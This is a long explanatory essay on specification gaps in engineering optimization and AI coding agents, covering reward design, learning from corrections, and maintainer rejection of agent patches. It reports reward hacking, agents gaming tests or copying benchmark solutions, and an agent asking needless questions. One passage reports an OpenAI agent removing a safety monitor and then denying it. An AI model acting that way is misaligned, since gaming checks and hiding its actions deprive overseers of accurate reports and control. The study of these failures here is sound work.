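Here w̃ is the set of weights in the stated reward, w* is the designer's true weights, and M̃ is the practice setting. φ counts what the robot encounters there when it follows w̃, such as squares of grass, and E means the average. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The formula assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the practice setting. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w*. The robot plans for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it drives around the lava.

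It did so in simulation even when nobody had built a lava detector and the reward depended on raw sensor readings. It did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. Those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, which made it harder for the program to work out which rewards were plausible.

A program can read a brief for a bracket the same way. The brief's author may have been thinking of conventional brackets, nearly all of which leave the bolts clear, so the brief is poor evidence that blocking a bolt is harmless. Suppose one design scores 100 for stiffness but blocks a bolt, and another scores 97 and leaves it clear. If the penalty for a blocked bolt could be anything from 0 to 20, the first design might score only 80, and a cautious program would choose the second.

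But the program can do this only if it can represent blocked bolts. It would also tend to avoid every other unfamiliar shape, including good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest following up with questions to the designer. They also use a simple model of designers' mistakes and leave systematic errors for later work.

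More recent work still treats a stated reward as provisional. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a reward less weight where it is uncertain. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that revise a reward over several rounds, and reports that many design choices made little clear difference on new tasks. In a small study with two human judges, some of the resulting rewards led to high benchmark scores through unnatural or even harmful behaviour. Repeated revision doesn't help much if the score used to judge each revision omits the same requirements as the reward.

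### Corrections that fit no known feature

A program can also try to detect when a correction concerns something it doesn't measure. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from people's pushes. In one case, a woman pushes the arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot doesn't measure its distance from people, but it does measure its height above the table, and the push happens to lower the arm slightly. An ordinary learning program infers that she wants the cup nearer the table.

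Bobu and colleagues compare her push with the smallest push that would have changed the known measurements by the same amount:

β̂ = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect, and k is the number of directions the person can push in. Suppose k is 2 and lowering the cup takes a push of at least 1 unit. If someone pushes almost straight down with 1.1 units, β̂ is about 4.8, and the robot learns from the push. If someone pushes mostly sideways with 5 units and the cup sinks by the same amount, β̂ is about 0.04. That is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so the person probably wanted something else, and the robot hardly changes its goal.

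In a study with 12 participants, this method reduced unintended learning when people corrected for a feature missing from the robot's model, and did no significant harm when the model already included the feature. It did not identify the missing feature. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), has the same limitation.

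A similar check could work for brackets. Suppose the brief covers only mass and stiffness, and an engineer moves a strut and makes the part both heavier and less stiff. No trade-off between mass and stiffness can explain that edit. The engineer either wants something that isn't in the brief or has made a mistake, and it is worth asking which.

Researchers have since looked for ways to identify the missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, people teach a new feature by moving the robot from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to beside it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends this by letting people move objects while the robot's path stays the same, so only the moved object can explain a change in how they judge the path. An engineer could do something similar by giving the software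 the same bracket with and without a wrench on the bolt.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for gaps in the examples. If people always treat a feature the same way, it probably matters to them and the examples specify it well. If their treatment of it varies widely, the examples may not have covered it, and the robot asks for new ones that do. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such gaps to choose which comparisons to show people. By this reasoning, if a company's old pump brackets vary in thickness but always leave 30 millimetres of clearance beside the bolts, the clearance is probably a requirement, though possibly an outdated one.

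### What existing arrangements reveal

The old brackets are evidence even if nobody ever corrects a design. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed this idea for household robots. If a robot enters a room where people have been walking about and finds a fragile vase still intact, the people probably took care not to break it. The program considers everything that might have happened earlier:

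p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over all histories τ that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the room as the robot finds it, and θ is a possible set of preferences. The program finds the θ that makes s₀ most likely. In tests, the robot learned to walk around the vase, although its instructions mentioned only a door.

Two other tests show where this can fail. In one, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The program inferred that the owner wanted both a running train and fewer batteries, since the evidence hardly distinguished the two, but the robot still behaved correctly. In the other, the vase stood far from any route the owner would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot broke it.

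The distant vase example shows a limit on what a system can learn from old brackets. A gap beside a bolt can be evidence of a requirement if a human designer might otherwise have filled it. But an optimizer can put struts where no conventional designer would have considered them, and empty space there in old brackets is no evidence of a requirement. Shah and colleagues also had to specify the relevant features by hand and assume that the program had a correct model of how the room worked.

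*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later placed this kind of evidence in a single mathematical framework with corrections, rewards and punishments. In research on tidying robots, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) reports that earlier methods based on language models tend to generalize poorly, either copying one arrangement too closely or inferring rules that are too broad. Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, instead describe people's preferences with four readable reasons, such as keeping frequently used items within reach. Users can disagree with a reason like that more easily than with a list of learned weights.

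### Training on invalid designs

Engineers can also use refused designs to train software that generates new ones. Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, point out that such software is usually trained only on valid designs, so it has no examples of what to avoid. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces designs and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. They trained the second network to distinguish valid, invalid and generated designs, and rewarded the first for producing designs that looked valid. They also added a term to the training objective that rewarded variety, because a generator trained to avoid invalid designs may otherwise produce the same few safe shapes.

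This approach was tried on topology optimization, where generated structures often contain pieces that are not connected to the rest. Results on other problems were less consistent.

| Problem | Training data | Invalid designs |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | Valid designs only | 32.8% |
| Structures | Also valid designs with floating patches added | 17.6% |
| Structures | Also disconnected designs from an earlier generator | 14.8% |
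| Ship hulls | Valid designs only | 94.0% |
| Ship hulls | Also invalid hulls | 92.1% |
| Bicycle frames | Valid designs only | 4.8% |
| Bicycle frames | Also invalid frames | 5.5% |

(The increase for bicycle frames was within the normal variation between runs.)

The network learned more from an earlier generator's real failures than from artificial ones, probably because the real failures were closer to being valid. The researchers needed an automatic check to collect these failures, which is simple for floating pieces. No such check exists for "a mechanic would hate this", so an engineer would have to judge every example. The method also assumes that almost no design is both valid and invalid, but two engineers may well disagree about the same bracket.

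A label of "invalid" doesn't indicate what is wrong with a design. A network trained on thousands of examples may learn to associate the label with floating pieces, but a company collects only a few refusals in a year, and a network trained on those could easily associate it with some other feature that the refused parts happen to share.

### Learning prejudices and mistakes

All these methods learn from people's choices, including those made for bad reasons. In the drone experiment, pictures led many people to give up a better-scoring design for a conventional one. A program trained on their choices would probably learn to keep propellers level with the body, whether or not that made a better drone. It would then apply that preference to every new design, and people would see fewer of the unusual shapes that might have changed their minds. A company should therefore test an objection before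 turning it into a rule.

People's judgements can also change as they gain experience. An engineer may refuse branching parts in the first year and accept them in the third, after seeing some survive load tests. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a program can draw poor conclusions if it wrongly models how people learn. In some small examples, though, it could infer more from a person who was still learning than from one who wasn't.

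TACIT first deletes any limit that a user's plan violates, then rejects any repair that would forbid one of those plans. If a user overrides a genuine safety limit by mistake, TACIT removes the limit and cannot restore it in a form that rules out the mistake. Bouscary and colleagues' test of imperfect corrections didn't cover this kind of error, because all the plans obeyed the true limits. Those plans were up to 5% worse than the best, and the success rate with DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 45.3% to 40.5%. For a real part, somebody would have to mark certain limits as permanent.

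Overfitting is a danger even if every correction is right. When Bouscary and colleagues used cuts alone, the repaired model explained every past case in 33.2% of runs but gave good plans for all the new cases in only 14.7%. In more than half of the apparently perfect repairs, the program had found a pattern in the past cases but missed the rule behind it. A company can check for overfitting by holding back some corrections and testing whether the repaired model predicts them.

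More examples do not always reveal a missing requirement. TACIT succeeded in 36.3% of runs with 32 past cases and in 43.2% with 256, but every case in a scenario came from the same hidden model. A company that makes pump brackets, seat frames and antenna mounts may have 32 corrections but fewer than five about any one rule.

### Corrections that nobody records

Engineers mostly rework computed designs instead of refusing them. This should help a learning system, since a reworked part shows what was acceptable as well as what wasn't. But a program can learn from the change only if somebody keeps both versions. For example, if someone had filed only the finished drawing of Aman's lifting bracket, there would have been no record that the brief had left out the longer mount.

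*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which concerns instructions to AI agents, includes "the alternatives that were rejected without record" in the gap between what users want and what they ask for. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the makers of some engineering datasets generate many designs and discard the invalid ones. They describe these invalid examples as essentially free, but that is true only if somebody saves them.

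An incomplete record can also mislead the system. TACIT assumes that if a user left a plan unchanged, the user considered it the best or close to it. But some engineers accept a flawed part because they are busy or intend to fix it later in another program, and their acceptance is then treated as evidence in favour of the flaw. The newcomers who accepted Fusion 360's default settings without understanding them would have produced many such examples. Engineers who give up on the software provide no examples at all, although they may have the strongest objections.

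The simplest remedy is to save the computed and edited shapes together and ask the engineer for a short reason for the change. TACIT's designers assumed that users would correct a plan without diagnosing the model, which is realistic for busy planners. But a note reading "each machine needs a motor" would have ruled out the two-machine limit after a single correction. A reason such as "no room for the wrench" also identifies something to measure, which the two shapes alone may not. Reasons can be wrong, so the company should still check them against later corrections.

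## Does the same gap appear when AI agents do other work?

Software projects already keep many of the records that engineering companies lose. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits with a description. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, accept ("merge") the request, ask for changes or close it, and the website hosting the project keeps the edits and the discussion. AI agents now submit many pull requests, and automatic tests can score their code. This makes software the best place to measure how often people reject work that passes its tests.

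### Code that passes its tests and is still refused

In March 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, made the most direct measurement of this gap. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which an agent writes a patch and an automatic grader runs tests on it. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any pull request. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

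The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% merge rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%. The five models' merge rates averaged about 35 percentage points below their automated scores before this adjustment, and still about 24 points below after it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would still have failed review.

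The maintainers gave three main kinds of reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches didn't properly fix the issue, some broke something else in the project, and the rest worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Better tests could have caught many of the faults in the first two groups. The third group is more like a bracket whose bolts no wrench can reach, because the code works but is harder for the next person to change.

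A newer model can also score higher on tests without its work becoming much more acceptable to maintainers. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, so the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed.

METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it does not regard the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the issues were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

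The reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted, although they rated the average one about 90% ready. Many rejections were therefore about the last few corrections. But the results were very similar when METR counted every patch rated more than 80% ready as a success, so strictness about small details doesn't explain the gap.

### Models from 2026

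Nobody appears to have repeated METR's experiment on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed "blockers", the criteria a solution must meet for them to accept it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others get a weighted score that includes qualities such as readability.

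In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are not merge rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers a later revision, notes that Cognition separately reports the share of solutions that pass. That share must be at least as high as the score, because a passing solution can earn at most 100%. The tasks and standards also differ from METR's, so these figures can't be used to tell whether the gap has narrowed.

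One example of a blocker comes from a task in which the agent had to create a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning message in a program. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these messages will be saved. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

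In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported how often models produce what it calls a "tasteful" solution. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, more than four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 30.5%. Each of the three succeeded on 33 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks. At least one of them succeeded on 55 tasks, and on 24 of those only one did. Newer models have improved, but the requirements they overlook seem to depend on the model as well as the task.

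### Tests that ask for too much

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* shows that a stated objective can include too many requirements, not just too few, as in the examples so far. The company audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five experienced software engineers examined every suspicious task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends using it.

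Some of the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Others were too strict and failed working code because it lacked particular details that the task description never mentioned. In other tasks, the description left out a requirement that the hidden tests enforced, or suggested the wrong behaviour. According to OpenAI, programmers wrote the strict tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

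A brief for a bracket can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer copies a 6-millimetre minimum wall thickness from an old cast bracket into the brief for a milled one. The optimizer will never propose a sound design with 3-millimetre walls, and nobody will know that one existed. This mistake is harder to notice than a missing requirement, which produces a part that someone can object to. Marking every gap in an old part as an obstacle carries the same risk.

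Overly strict tests could affect METR's result too, because METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the grader. METR checked 27 issues and found only one where the grader had rejected an acceptable patch. Correcting for that rate made little difference to the result, but METR had not chosen the 27 issues at random.

### Three reasons for failure

A maintainer who refuses a patch may be seeing the result of three quite different problems.

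One is a missing requirement. The agent followed its instructions, but they left out something the maintainer wanted. Clearer instructions or a question from the agent can fix this.

Another explanation is that the agent knew what people wanted and got around the check anyway. More detailed instructions are unlikely to help in that case, because the agent already had the information. In a recent example, one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and later denied it, according to a disclosure OpenAI made in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The denial suggests that the agent had enough information to know the removal was unwelcome. It isn't proof, since language models also make false statements about their own actions by mistake.

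Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI explains that FrontierCode 1.1 gives a score of zero to any run in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online. A copied solution can pass every test, but copying defeats the purpose of testing the agent. Such a run doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat, because agents may use the internet for legitimate reasons and could misjudge which lookups are allowed.

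The remaining possibility is that the agent had the right goal and tried to meet it, but lacked the skill to write working code. This probably explains many of the patches in METR's study that failed to fix the issue, although the tests were also flawed, since they passed these patches.

A topology optimizer can produce a design that looks like cheating, such as a checkerboard, but it has no knowledge of what the engineer wanted. With a language model, people have to ask what it knew, and they often can't tell from the patch alone. In the LOG_WARNING task, the instructions were to use the function for every warning, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have missed the point of the request, or the maintainer may have left a convention unstated.

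A second attempt can help separate the causes. If the maintainer explains the objection and the agent then writes an acceptable patch, the agent probably lacked information the first time. If it fails again, it probably lacks the skill. If it could describe the requirement correctly before it started but evaded it anyway, better instructions won't solve the problem. METR's agents had only one attempt, so its results cannot show how many rejections each cause accounts for.

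### How far the comparison with brackets holds

Sigmund's program has no information about walls, pumps or wrenches beyond what the user enters. A language model is trained on a large amount of writing about how people work, including code and arguments about code, so it can supply some requirements that nobody states. FrontierCode depends on this ability. Its task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and Lu and colleagues expect the agent to work out the maintainer's intent from the same information a human contributor would have.

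If an engineer rejects a design because the optimizer blocked a bolt, the fault is in the brief. A coding agent that ignores a convention visible throughout the project may therefore be at fault itself, because a competent newcomer would have followed the convention. Still, a model can't learn from general text that one company leaves 30 millimetres beside its bolts, or why.

Agents can also revise their work when someone explains a problem. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. In 28 cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer edited the code before merging it. The reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, the set-up of automatic checks and the project's conventions, and seldom with the main function of the code.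 METR's agents could not learn such things from a reviewer, so the gap METR measured is a better guide to how often a person has to step in than to how often the work is useless.

However, reviewers did not often visibly step in. Maintainers merged 288 of the 364 accepted requests with no sign of feedback or edits. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Peralta and colleagues looked here only at accepted work, and projects differ in how closely they review submissions.

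Code is also faster to test, since a project's tests may take minutes while a fatigue test on a bracket can take weeks. An agent can try a change, read the errors and correct it many times in an afternoon, which helps it meet every requirement the tests cover. It also has more chances to fit the code to the tests at the expense of whatever they leave out, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Some faults in software also take a long time to appear. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merge would later need a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' merges would. The merges that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the others when maintainers accepted them. People may give agents different kinds of jobs, which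 could explain part of the difference.

The same agent made 69.6% of those later fixes. An engineer who finds a weak strut after delivery must recall or reinforce the part, but developers can often replace faulty code within hours. They can therefore reasonably accept code on weaker evidence than an engineer would need for a bracket, unless the code controls something that can hurt people or destroy data.

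### What OpenAI leaves to the model's judgement

If an agent can guess at unstated requirements, someone has to decide how far it should act on those guesses. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

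Instructions are usually still the clearest signal of what a person values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes the chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The model should also treat earlier conversations and other context as evidence of what people want, and follow relevant social and professional norms. Like implied terms in a contract, these norms cover some of what the instructions leave unstated.

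OpenAI's updated Model Spec, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in situations its users "did not fully anticipate", but one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision the user has already made.

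Suppose someone asks such a model for the lightest bracket that will hold a pump, and the model notices that one strut blocks the wall bolts. Under the Spec, it should mention the bolts, perhaps also offer a heavier version with the strut moved, and let the user choose. Delivering the lightest bracket without comment would take the request too literally. Delivering the heavier one without explanation would take the decision away from the user, who may plan to fit the bracket once and never remove it.

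This leaves the model to judge which consequences are worth raising. It can mention too few and forget the wrench, or mention so many that people stop reading, as they might have with the agent in Yang and Wang's tests that asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The revision also moves the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

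The Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always behave that way. Constantin reports that the company acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Practices that carry over

Independent review is useful for both brackets and code, especially if the reviewer doesn't know who or what produced the work. Reviewers should also examine the checks themselves. FrontierCode takes the tests an agent wrote, runs them on the original, faulty code, and requires them to fail. An engineer could test an automatic check for wrench clearance the same way, by running it on a bracket known to block its bolts and confirming that the check rejects it.

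The people who wrote the FrontierCode tasks went further and tested their own criteria. Each tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the expected one to see whether the criteria would reject it. Someone writing a design brief could do both tests on paper. Sketching an absurd bracket that satisfies the brief may reveal a missing requirement, and checking a proven old bracket against the brief may reveal a requirement that is too strict.

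A human baseline keeps people from blaming the software for the reviewers' inconsistency. If METR had not included human patches, its gap would have looked about 11 points wider. An engineering company could create a similar baseline by mixing a few brackets that have served well for years into a review of optimized ones, as long as the reviewers don't recognize them. If the reviewers reject a third of the old brackets, rejecting a third of the new ones is little evidence against the optimizer.

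Reviewers also need to record why they refuse work, and even in software projects they often don't. Of 353 rejected pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failed tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the same change. For the remaining 33.1%, the researchers could find no reason.

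Other samples show a similar pattern. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed 38% of 600 rejected pull requests to reviewers abandoning them and 22% to problems in the code. In 4% of cases, maintainers said they didn't want the feature. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists ambiguous requirements among the causes in its sample of 306, but the most common single cause was long inactivity, at 17.3%.

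A program that learned from overrides would make serious mistakes if it treated every closed pull request as a judgement on the code. It would also learn little about prejudice against AI-written code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found open distrust of such code in only 1.8% of the rejections it studied, but most of the rejections studied came with no feedback or followed a period of inactivity, and a maintainer who dislikes AI-written code can close a request without saying so.
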